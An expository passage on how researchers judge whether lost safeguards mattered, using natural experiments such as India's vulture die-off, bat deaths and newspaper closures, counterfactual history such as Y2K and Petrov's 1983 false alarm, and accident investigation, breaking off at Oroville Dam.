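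The batfish experiment was reversible partly by luck, because the researchers did not know beforehand which fish, if any, would clear the plots. But they had let seaweed overrun only 50 square metres, which divers could have weeded by hand. No one should deliberately run a trial that could do permanent damage over a large area, although disease, accidents and new laws sometimes remove safeguards on that scale.

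## Natural experiments: safeguards lost by accident or by law

When a disease, an accident or a court ruling removes a safeguard in some places and leaves it in others, researchers can compare the two in what they call a natural experiment. Such an experiment can be much larger than any deliberate trial, but nobody assigned the places at random, so they may have differed before the safeguard was removed.

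### Difference-in-differences

If local newspapers act as a check on local government, losing one might raise the interest rate that local governments pay to borrow, because lenders charge more if they expect waste or default. *Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) compared new bonds from American counties that lost a daily newspaper with bonds from counties that didn't, matched by state and year.

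| Average interest rate on new bonds | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a newspaper | 4.047% | 3.556% | −0.491 |
| Matched counties | 4.062% | 3.526% | −0.536 |

Interest rates were falling everywhere, but they fell by 0.045 percentage points less in the counties that lost a newspaper. Someone who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that losing a newspaper makes borrowing cheaper. The 0.045 is the difference between the two differences, −0.491 − (−0.536), so the method is called difference-in-differences.

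The method assumes that if the newspapers had stayed open, rates in the first row's counties would have fallen by 0.536 points, as they did in the second row's, to 3.511 percent. The actual figure was 3.556 percent.

The parallel trends assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the loss. They don't have to start at the same level. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Even if they did, something else could have affected only one group when the loss occurred. For example, if the newspapers closed because the local factories were closing, borrowing costs might have risen anyway.

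### India's vultures

India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, which fed on dead livestock. The country has over 500 million farm animals, and religious rules keep people from eating many of those that die. Frank and Sudarshan report that vultures can finish a dead cow in 40 minutes and that their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria. Dogs and rats also eat carrion, but they leave flesh behind and spread diseases such as rabies.

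People had used diclofenac as a painkiller since 1973. After a patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies made cheap copies, and from 1994 farmers gave the drug to cattle. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure within weeks, and the vulture population fell by more than 95 percent in a few years. Scientists didn't identify the cause until 2004.

The vulture die-off was useful to researchers because its timing depended on a patent rather than on events in particular Indian districts, and because people could not prepare for an effect they did not expect.

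No one had counted vultures district by district, so Frank and Sudarshan had to work out where the birds had lived from maps of the three affected species' ranges. They measured how much of each district the ranges covered, then put the top two-thirds of districts in a high-suitability group and the rest in a comparison group. For several hundred North American bird species, the same kind of map proved a good guide to how many birds there were.

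The main sample had 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the drug reached cattle, but then rose in the high-suitability districts. The gap between the groups had shifted by 0.65 deaths per 1,000 people a year by 1996 and by about 1.4 by 2005. Most of the rise came before about 2000, by which time few vultures were left.

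Indian districts registered only about half of all deaths at the time. This matters less when comparing changes in death rates than when comparing their levels, unless registration improved faster where vultures had lived. States run the registers, so Frank and Sudarshan allowed each state its own steady trend. Their preferred estimate, for 2000 to 2005, is 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 4.7 percent of the national death rate.

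The size of the effect depends heavily on such choices. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Districts | Adjustment | Extra deaths per 1,000 a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Changes shared by a region | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
| 153 | Also a steady trend for each state | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 153 | Any state-wide change in any year | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
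| 324, some with gaps in their records | Changes shared by a region | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| 324, some with gaps in their records | Also a steady trend for each state | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |

Allowing for state trends probably removes some of the real effect, because deaths that rise gradually as vultures disappear look much like a trend. But leaving the trends out could mean attributing unrelated changes in deaths to the loss of vultures. The estimate in the last row can't be clearly distinguished from zero, and other versions of the calculation on the larger sample gave only 0.16 or 0.17. In urban areas, the larger sample still gave a clear increase of about 0.6.

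Frank and Sudarshan convert the 4.7 percent into 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. Applying 0.48 per 1,000 to all 430 million would give about twice as many, so the total may cover only the districts that lost many vultures. The total is at least as uncertain as the rate used to calculate it. Valuing each death at $665,000, they estimate the damage at $69.4 billion a year.

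If rotting carcasses were killing people, the loss of vultures should have raised death rates more where there were more livestock. Districts with both good vulture habitat and many livestock did have a further 0.6 deaths per 1,000, but this estimate fell to 0.18 and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers controlled for state-wide changes in each year.

They also looked for the steps in between:

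- **Rabies:** national sales of rabies vaccine, which doctors give after animal bites, rose sharply after 1996.
- **Dogs:** in 2012, the first year with a proper count of feral dogs, there were more of them where vultures used to live. There may have been more before the collapse too.
- **Water:** in urban areas that had lost vultures, dissolved oxygen fell and faecal bacteria more than doubled, as one would expect if people dumped carcasses in rivers. The monitoring records had many gaps, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

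The main result held up under several checks. Dropping any one district or state made little difference. Hospitals and doctors did not become noticeably scarcer in the affected districts than elsewhere. When the researchers randomly assigned districts to the two groups, the estimates clustered around zero, and the actual estimate was far from that cluster.

The evidence that the vultures were load-bearing is strong, but the 4.7 percent estimate is much less certain. It could be too low, because the comparison districts also had some vultures to lose.

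Frank and Sudarshan estimate that incinerating all of India's dead cows, as a backup for vultures, would cost about $768 million a year, roughly a ninetieth of the damage. But farmers would have to bring the carcasses to the incinerators, which they didn't have to do for vultures. One modern machine in Delhi went unused for years.

### Bats, insecticide and infant deaths

Many North American bats eat insects that damage crops. White-nose syndrome, a deadly fungal disease first detected in 2006, has been spreading among them. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, compared counties before and after the disease arrived with counties it hadn't yet reached. He found that farmers in affected counties used 31.1 percent more insecticide, and that infant mortality rose by 7.9 percent.

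*Loss of bats to lethal fungus linked to 1300 child deaths*, on the website of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), puts the number of extra infant deaths at 1,334. Frank also tested whether unemployment, the opioid epidemic, the weather, differences among mothers or genetically modified crops could explain the results, and none did.

If he is right, the farmers had a backup for the bats, but it harmed others. Someone who checked only the harvest might have thought that the bats didn't matter.

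A group of German toxicologists and statisticians, several of them at the federal agency that assesses pesticide risks, rejected the conclusion. Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, made these objections among others:

- Frank linked the disease to insecticide use, and the disease to infant deaths, but never tested the link between insecticide use and infant deaths.
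- Most of the year-by-year estimates for infant deaths were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The result became statistically significant only after he pooled years.
- Between the fourth and fifth years after the disease arrived, the estimate for infant deaths fell while the one for insecticide use kept rising.
- Officials confirmed the disease a median of two years after they first suspected it, so nobody knows exactly when each county lost its bats.
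- Averages for a county can hide what happens to individual mothers. Average income may stay the same while half the mothers grow poorer and lose access to good care.

Frank replied that any other cause would have had to follow the disease's spread in both time and place, and that his data could not support a direct estimate because many different insecticides may affect health in complicated ways. The critics were not persuaded, and in *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (2025) they asked why he had not used a different method and why no one had tested the blood of mothers and babies for insecticides.

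The objection about averages is the weaker part of their case. As Frank points out, mothers' hidden poverty would distort the result only if it had spread across the country along with the bat disease. The lack of evidence linking insecticides to the deaths is a more serious problem. Difference-in-differences can show that infant deaths rose where bats died without showing why. That might be enough for deciding whether to protect bats, but deciding whether to restrict insecticides requires knowing that insecticides caused the deaths. The imprecise yearly estimates are a problem for both decisions. The bat study is a good reason to test mothers and babies in affected counties for insecticides, but it is much weaker evidence of a load-bearing safeguard than the vulture study.

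### Newspapers that closed

Local newspapers are mostly by-product safeguards. They can help lower a county's borrowing costs, but few people buy them for that reason. Gao and colleagues searched the archives of newspapers that later closed and found that each had published about 150 articles a year mentioning local government and its budget, compared with about 750 mentioning football.

The difference of 0.045 percentage points in the earlier table did not adjust for differences between the bonds. With fuller adjustments, 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015 raised the rate on new bonds by about 0.055 points. For bonds that a government repays from a particular project, such as a toll road, the rise was 0.106 points. An extra tenth of a point costs about $650,000 over the life of an average bond issue of $65 million. Many of the newspapers counted as closed had cut back to fewer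 than four days a week, but leaving those out made no significant difference.

The obvious worry is that a failing local economy killed the newspaper and raised the borrowing costs as well. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out in three ways:

1. **Neighbouring counties.** A regional slump should affect both a county and its neighbour. Rates rose by 0.073 points more in the county that lost its newspaper.
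2. **Counties with other newspapers.** Where few newspapers had existed, a closure raised rates by 0.103 points. Where there were many, it had no significant effect, although a slump should have raised rates there too.
3. **Craigslist.** This website of free classified advertisements took revenue from newspapers as it spread from city to city. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, presumably for reasons unrelated to how well the county was run. Closures that resulted from it raised rates by 0.04 to 0.06 points.

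After a closure, county governments also hired more people and ran larger deficits, which fits the idea that nobody was watching them. Rates rose significantly only on uninsured bonds, whose buyers would lose money if the government defaulted.

The second test also shows masking. A county with many newspapers can lose one after another without any visible effect, until only one or two are left.

Newspapers may restrain companies as well as governments. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) examined 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 sites belonging to listed companies. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. Most of the effect came from counties that had only one newspaper.

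These figures count only the violations that regulators caught. If regulators get some of their leads from newspapers, a closure could make a company's record look cleaner while its conduct gets worse. Heese and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably too low. Any study of a lost watchdog has this problem if the watchdog helped produce the data.

Not every newspaper was a working safeguard, either. Gao and colleagues mention that the local press near a DuPont chemical plant played down the company's pollution. DuPont was the area's largest employer. Local governments are seldom big advertisers, so newspapers may find them easier to criticise than a major local company.

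### Shelby County v. Holder

A 2013 Supreme Court decision ended preclearance, the federal review of voting changes in certain places. Preclearance applied to changes as small as moving a polling station (Votebeat, 2024). Because the decision affected some counties and not others on a single day, it is well suited to difference-in-differences analysis.

The majority had a serious case that the formula was out of date. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) explains that the original formula covered places that had used devices such as literacy tests and had registered less than half of their voting-age population by November 1964. Congress last added places in 1975. By 2013 literacy tests were long gone, and Black and white voters in the South had been registering at similar rates since the 1980s. Chief Justice Roberts noted that Black turnout had overtaken white turnout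 in five of the six states the law originally covered and trailed by less than half a percentage point in the sixth, according to the Brennan Center's *Racial Turnout Gap Grew in Jurisdictions Previously Covered*. The Court left Congress free to write a new formula based on current conditions.

Equal turnout could mean that discrimination had faded, as the majority believed, or that preclearance was holding it back, as Justice Ginsburg argued when she compared preclearance to an umbrella in a rainstorm. The Justice Department objected to only 76 proposed changes between 2000 and 2012, but that figure is ambiguous too. Komisarchik and White note that officials may have stopped proposing changes they expected the department to block.

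Texas announced within a day of the decision that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal review had suspended. Komisarchik and White found that formerly covered states became 44 percentage points more likely to require photo identification, relative to the trend elsewhere.

Preclearance may also have reduced discrimination in work it did not regulate. In a 2012 study, researchers sent questions to local election officials and found that the officials discriminated by ethnicity when choosing whom to answer, except in covered places. Officials never needed permission to answer a letter, so perhaps those in covered places behaved better because they knew the federal government was watching. When other researchers ran a similar test after 2013, the formerly covered places were no different from the rest.

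It is much less clear whether fewer people voted as a result.

| Study | Data | Effect on the racial turnout gap |
|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | County voter records, 2008–2020 | No significant change |
| Cirillo and Milyo | Survey with checked voting records, 2008–2024 | No evidence of harm |
| Morris and Miller | Nearly a billion voter records, 2008–2022 | Grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties |

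Komisarchik and White's main estimate is that the gap between Black and white turnout widened by 0.7 percentage points in formerly covered counties, relative to elsewhere. Given the margin of error, the gap could have widened by about 2.3 points or narrowed by about 0.9. This range rules out a return to the turnout gaps of the 1950s, but not a change large enough to swing a close election.

Cirillo and Milyo (2026), in *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference*, also tested a popular explanation for such results, that anger at the decision raised turnout among minority voters and so hid the harm. They found no support for it.

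Kevin Morris and Michael Miller reached the opposite conclusion in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (University at Buffalo, 2025) by comparing covered counties with similar uncovered ones. They estimate that the growing turnout gap had led to hundreds of thousands of lost votes by 2022. It grew most where the Justice Department had previously blocked a policy, as one would expect if preclearance had been limiting the gap. *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022) also found that the gap widened.

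The studies use different years, records and comparison counties, any of which could explain why they disagree. Comparing the same states before and after preclearance ended doesn't settle the question. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, reports that the gap between white and Black turnout grew by 9.2 to 20.9 points in five of the six original states between 2012 and 2020. But Morris and Miller found the gap growing across the country, and 2012 was an unusual starting point because Barack Obama was running for re-election. Roberts also relied on turnout figures, but high Black turnout in Obama's elections doesn't show what would happen without preclearance.

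On present evidence, preclearance was load-bearing against strict identification laws, but whether it was load-bearing for turnout is uncertain. The turnout studies also measure its value only while another safeguard, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, was in place. Section 2 bans discriminatory voting rules everywhere, but someone usually has to sue after the rule has passed. In 2016 a federal court struck down restrictions that North Carolina had passed soon after *Shelby County*, but the case took three years. Section 2 came before the Supreme Court in 2025, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and if it is weakened, the loss of preclearance could matter more than these studies found.

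As for the present law, preclearance is still suspended, because Congress has not passed a new formula.

### Losses that nobody studies

A natural experiment can reveal a load-bearing safeguard only after somebody has lost it. That is too late for them, but others can sometimes still protect the same safeguard. For example, vultures are also declining in Africa and Europe, and farmers in many countries still use diclofenac.

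Which losses researchers study also matters, because people investigate when something goes wrong. When a practice disappears and nothing happens, usually no one writes a paper about it, although countries that prepared little for Y2K are a well-known exception.

Suppose 1,000 practices disappear and 20 of them were load-bearing. If researchers study half of the losses that cause harm and 1 percent of the rest, they will study about ten load-bearing safeguards and ten practices that did nothing. A reader of those studies would conclude that half of all abandoned practices were load-bearing, when the true share is 2 percent. Journals would increase this overestimate if they preferred to publish the ten studies that found an effect.

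Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing which removals to study before looking at the results. For example, they might take every inspection rule that a government repealed in a certain year and track what happened after each repeal. This would also give a better estimate of the share of unexplained practices that turn out to matter, which the organisation with five hundred inspections needed to know.

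Studies of lost safeguards would need decent records from before each removal. India had no district counts of vultures in 1990, so Frank and Sudarshan had to use range maps. It also had no proper count of feral dogs until 2012, so they could not establish a trend in dog numbers. An organisation that is about to drop a check can start recording a year or two beforehand the harms that the check might be preventing. It can also drop the check in some offices first, which gives it a comparison group.

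### Carrying a result to another place

In the notation used for the night watchman, a natural experiment estimates *d* × *s* × *u* for the places in the study. A safeguard may work just as well elsewhere (the same *s*), but the place may face fewer demands or have a better backup. A country where trucks collect every dead cow would lose far less than India did if its vultures died, because its *u* is close to zero.

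*Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, by the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, extends a result from Gao and colleagues beyond the counties they studied. It applies their average effect, 0.086 points, to the share of each state's population living in places short of local news. But Gao and colleagues excluded the 1,863 counties that had no daily newspaper at any time in their study period, most of them small and thinly populated. Those counties may have found other ways to watch their officials, so the effect of losing a newspaper may not apply to them. The $1.1 billion estimate could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the original study.

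A result is more likely to apply elsewhere when researchers know what the effect depends on. The vulture study suggests checking how many animals die nearby and what else disposes of the carcasses, and the newspaper study suggests checking how many newspapers are left. A reviewer in another country can check these factors without waiting for a collapse.

The method fails when everyone loses a safeguard at the same time. If diclofenac had killed every vulture in the world in one year, and every district had depended on them equally, death rates would have risen everywhere, and there would have been no less-affected districts to compare against.

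## Counterfactual history: reconstructing what would have happened

Researchers also have nothing to compare when a safeguard acts only once, but they can still try to work out what would have happened without it. A claim about what would have happened is a counterfactual. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that nearly every statement about causes implies one. Anyone who says a watchman prevented a theft is also saying there would have been a theft without him. Some historians nevertheless think counterfactuals have no place in their work, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games".

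Suppose that one night in 1950 a harbour master ordered twelve fishing boats to stay in port, a storm came, and nobody drowned. To find out whether the order saved anyone, a historian could take four steps:

1. **Name the safeguard.** Here it is the order given that night, not everything the harbour master ever did for the port.
2. **Change as little of the past as possible.** The historian might suppose that the harbour master was ill and that a more lenient deputy was on duty.
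3. **Trace the consequences through documented mechanisms.** Weather records show when the storm arrived, and sales records show where the boats usually fished.
4. **Look for evidence that would differ between the rival accounts.** If the captains would have stayed in port anyway, their wage books may show that they had already sent their crews home.

The second step is hard because the result can depend on how the safeguard disappears. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have had bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if he hadn't gone shopping. Similarly, a port whose harbour master is ill still has its weather station, but a port whose town can no longer afford a harbour master may have lost its weather station too.

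### Six criteria

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in 1996.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question | No order to stay in port; drownings that night |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit together | If the deputy gives no order because the forecast is good, the same forecast can't also keep the captains at home |
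| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible | A different person is on duty, but the town, boats and storm are the same |
| Theoretical consistency | Fit well-established theory | How boats of that design behave in high waves |
| Statistical consistency | Fit well-established statistics | How often similar storms sank similar boats |
| Projectability | Make predictions that someone can check elsewhere | Nearby ports that gave no order should have lost boats |

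Logical consistency rules out more counterfactuals than one might expect. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because engineers would have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways, so Fogel could not assume a world with earlier cars but no railways.

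Levy thinks the statistical criterion is too strict as a requirement, because many events lack good statistics. Documents can sometimes take their place, for example by showing what leaders intended to do if things went differently. He also warns that later events might have put history back on its old course. Some people blame the American escalation in Vietnam on a 1965 attack on a base at Pleiku. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy disagreed, saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. A historian of the harbour should likewise ask whether the coastguard would have called the boats back an hour later.

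March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations can learn from events that have happened once or never. They described two strategies. One is to study the few available events in much more detail and from several points of view. The other is to simulate experience using near-histories, which almost happened, and hypothetical histories, which could have happened under other conditions. For the harbour, a near-history might be the night a boat barely made it home with a broken mast, and a hypothetical history might be the same storm arriving two hours earlier. Many industries now routinely record near misses.

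Both strategies are based on the idea that what happened is only one of several possible outcomes. If the boats had a 20 percent chance of sinking and came home safely, the port should learn from that risk as well as from the safe return. March and colleagues also considered whether such lessons are valid, since an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant, and they can all agree on the wrong interpretation.

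### The Year 2000 problem

The Y2K bug began in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. They kept doing it long after storage had become cheap, and a computer that stored the year 2000 as 00 could treat it as 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes an early case from 1992, in which a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88".

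Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. They could also make the program read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Many organisations replaced the whole system. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

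Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The committee counted hundreds of reported problems, but none caused serious disruption. A New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for a hundred years. The record understates the number of faults, because organisations had no reason to publicise those they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

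### Quiggin's case against the spending

John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) argues that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that places that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head later estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Yet Italy had no major failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made few preparations.

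Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and left the rest until they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure". He thinks the evidence for this was available before 2000. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. One consultancy had predicted that 35 percent of all Y2K failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

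Zero is a reasonable best estimate but not a safe upper limit. By the rule of three, a year with no critical failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three for that year, and so about six for 2000. Many of the systems that got through 1999 had also already received repairs, so their record is weaker evidence of what would have happened without any.

The comparison with Italy has a similar weakness. It works as a natural experiment only if Italy went without the repairs. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that when Italy's coordinator began contacting the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without telling the government. According to The Conversation, software companies also distributed their patches worldwide, so those who did nothing benefited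 from others' work.

Spending figures also suggest that Italy did more than its government's late start implies. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent about $97 on Y2K per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. The difference in total spending between Italy and the United States was probably larger, because these figures cover only 1999 and the Americans had started earlier, but Italy was still not an untreated comparison group.

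Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same. That may be right for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the patches and find out which equipment was faulty. By the time the latecomers started, automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents. Italy's experience therefore shows how much a country could save by letting others go first, but little about what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

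Other defenders of the spending say that the less prepared countries depended less on computers. That is plausible for poor countries, and for Russia and Ukraine, where engineers could run power stations by hand. Quiggin finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, and he seems to be right.

### What the clock tests showed

The best evidence comes from a test that few historians ever get to run. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what it would do in 2000 if nobody repaired it. Thomas gives several results:

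- In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.
- In 1998 a Swedish utility tried the same thing at a nuclear reactor. The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.
- Kraft tested 832 controllers in its food factories. About 10 percent of them used dates, and 4 percent of those had a fault, which comes to about three controllers.

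These tests settle part of the dispute. The fault was real, and without repairs it would have disabled some important systems. But a system that fails a test does not always cause a disaster; the Swedish reactor, for example, responded as a reactor should when its computers malfunction. The tests also showed that one of the main fears was greatly exaggerated. The Senate committee reports that experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into other equipment to fail, and that by late 1999 the estimate was 0.001 percent.

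Fix on failure also works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. A customer who receives a bill for $91,250 will complain and get it corrected, but these women had no reason to doubt their results.

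Some repairs also caused failures. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Anyone estimating the programme's benefits has to subtract the harm from such accidents.

The evidence does not show how much of the money was necessary, and the two sides could both be right. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, 20 of them critical, and each system has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault. Checking and repairing each system costs $1 million. The failure of a critical system would cost $500 million, while an ordinary system would cost $100,000 to fix after it broke.

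| Systems | Cost of checking and repairing | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 critical | $20 million | $1,000 million |
| 980 ordinary | $980 million | $9.8 million |
| All 1,000 | $1,000 million | $1,009.8 million |

The programme as a whole just about pays for itself, so its defenders can call the repairs worthwhile. But 98 percent of the money went on systems that the organisation should have left alone, which is roughly Quiggin's complaint. To assess real programmes this way, organisations would have had to record each fault they found, what it would have broken and what a later repair would have cost, and hardly anyone published such figures. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of a programme costing an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

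### The false alarm of 1983

Y2K involved millions of repairs. Reconstructing what would have happened is even harder when the possible safeguard was a single decision by one person.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

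Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although the common claim that he saved the world implies that he was the last barrier. His report went to senior officers, who would have had to persuade the country's leaders, and ground radar would have shown no missiles coming. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would ever have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was much less confident. He thought that those running the Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack, and that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated.

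The smallest change to history is to put a different officer on duty. Petrov himself thought this would have mattered, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learnt to obey orders, while he had had a civilian education. For a war to follow, however, at least four things would have had to happen:

1. The other officer reports the attack as real.
2. The general staff believes the report.
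3. The leaders decide before radar can contradict it.
4. They order a launch.

Nobody knows these probabilities. If the probability of each step, given the steps before it, could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the probability of war is between 0.01 and 6.25 percent. The highest figure is 625 times the lowest, although the estimates for each step differ only by a factor of five.

Long chains of reasoning usually have this problem. Levy warns that each extra step gives events another chance to take a different course. Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all happening. A distant disaster may still have been likely if several different chains could have led to it. The steps may also share a cause. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before the alarm, and the resulting tension could have made the officer, the generals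 and the leaders all readier to believe in an attack. An analyst who estimated each step separately, without allowing for this, would underestimate the chance of war.

One remedy is to ask only what would have happened next. Training manuals, interviews and records of other alarms could help to answer whether another officer would have reported an attack, but whether a war would have followed is mostly guesswork.

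Someone deciding whether to keep a human in Petrov's position may not need to know whether he was the last barrier to nuclear war. If a war would have killed 100 million people, even a 0.01 percent chance of one without his judgment amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. On these assumptions, his judgment was load-bearing that night, even though war would almost certainly have been avoided without it.

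### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was always likely to turn out that way. This hindsight bias makes people especially likely to undervalue quiet safeguards, since the outcome they know about is that nothing happened.

Umpleby reports that after Y2K an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the grid would work. Weiss replied that his colleagues had thought it would, but "We might have missed something." In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier, who ran a British campaign to get companies to prepare, compares the spending to fire insurance, which is not wasted if the house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair, but insurance can cost too much. Guenier concedes that companies perhaps overspent, and says he knew of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned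 more.

Dated documents partly protect against hindsight bias. The much lower estimate for chip failures appeared only in late 1999, so it isn't evidence that managers were foolish in 1998. Quiggin published his doubts in September 1999, which makes his argument more credible than that of someone who became a sceptic in January 2000. Levy reports that considering detailed scenarios in which events turned out differently also reduces the bias, up to a point.

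Historians could also test themselves by making explicit predictions about the past and checking them, though *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) observes that few have considered doing so. Before opening an archive, a historian could write down what the files should contain if a safeguard mattered and what they should contain if it didn't. A correct prediction would be stronger evidence than an explanation devised after reading the files.

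The historian Niall Ferguson goes further and would allow only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Levy finds this too strict, because people don't write everything down and some records disappear. Ferguson's rule would be especially unsuitable for by-product safeguards. No Indian official in 1990 seems to have considered what would happen without vultures, so the rule would exclude that counterfactual.

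### Choosing a convenient past

It is easy to bend a counterfactual towards a conclusion one already holds. Richard Ned Lebow argues that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. Paul Schroeder argues that avoiding the war would have taken too many changes, each too difficult. Lebow generally stresses chance and Schroeder stresses larger forces, so each reached the answer his view would suggest.

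The Y2K dispute has the same problem. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K services, Guenier had spent years warning companies about the bug, and the Senate committee was judging an effort it had promoted. Quiggin had a reputation as a sceptic to defend. None of this makes them wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to the clock tests than to anyone's overall verdict.

A counterfactual argument is more useful when it is specific enough for opponents to attack. Frank Harvey concluded that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election, contrary to what many people assume. He based this on Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. Scholars who disagree can say which of his steps they reject. Virmajoki proposes that historians map several possible pasts, each based on a different theory, instead of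 defending one. For a safeguard, that would mean estimating the harm under each account and checking whether the decision to keep it changes.

Quiggin suggests giving someone the job of disagreeing, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate", an official who collected the evidence against proposed saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983, and afterwards created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had been a significant obstacle. It may have been, but a pope who wanted more saints had reason both to abolish the office and to approve more candidates. To find out how much difference the devil's advocate made, a historian would have to examine the candidates approved after 1983 and judge which of them the old evidence-gathering would have stopped.

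## What investigations of accidents and near misses reveal

After an accident, investigators can see what happened once certain safeguards were gone, so they have to guess less about what would happen without them. A near miss, an event that could have become an accident but didn't, can show them which safeguard was left.

In well-known work published from 1990 onwards, the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator opening the wrong valve, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders or managers leave in a system and that may have no effect for years. Most organisations have several layers of defence, which Reason compared to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes that open, close and move as equipment wears out and staff come and go, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

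Suppose a hazard reaches a factory 1,000 times, and each of three layers independently stops 90 percent of whatever gets to it.

| What happens | Events |
|---|---|
| The first layer stops it | 900 |
| The second layer stops it | 90 |
| The third layer stops it | 9 |
| Accident | 1 |

The single accident shows only that all three layers can fail. Counting the near misses as well shows that ten events reached the third layer and that it stopped nine of them, whereas a clean record usually doesn't show how often a safeguard was needed. Without the third layer, there would have been ten accidents instead of one.

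Real layers are seldom this independent, and a latent condition may have disabled one of them long before anybody needs it.

### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in California, completed in 1968, is the tallest in the United States. It has two spillways for releasing surplus water. The main one has gates and a long concrete chute. The emergency spillway is a concrete wall next to it. If the lake rises above the wall, water pours over and runs down a natural hillside to the river. By the start of 2017, the emergency spillway had gone almost fifty years without being used, and so without failing.

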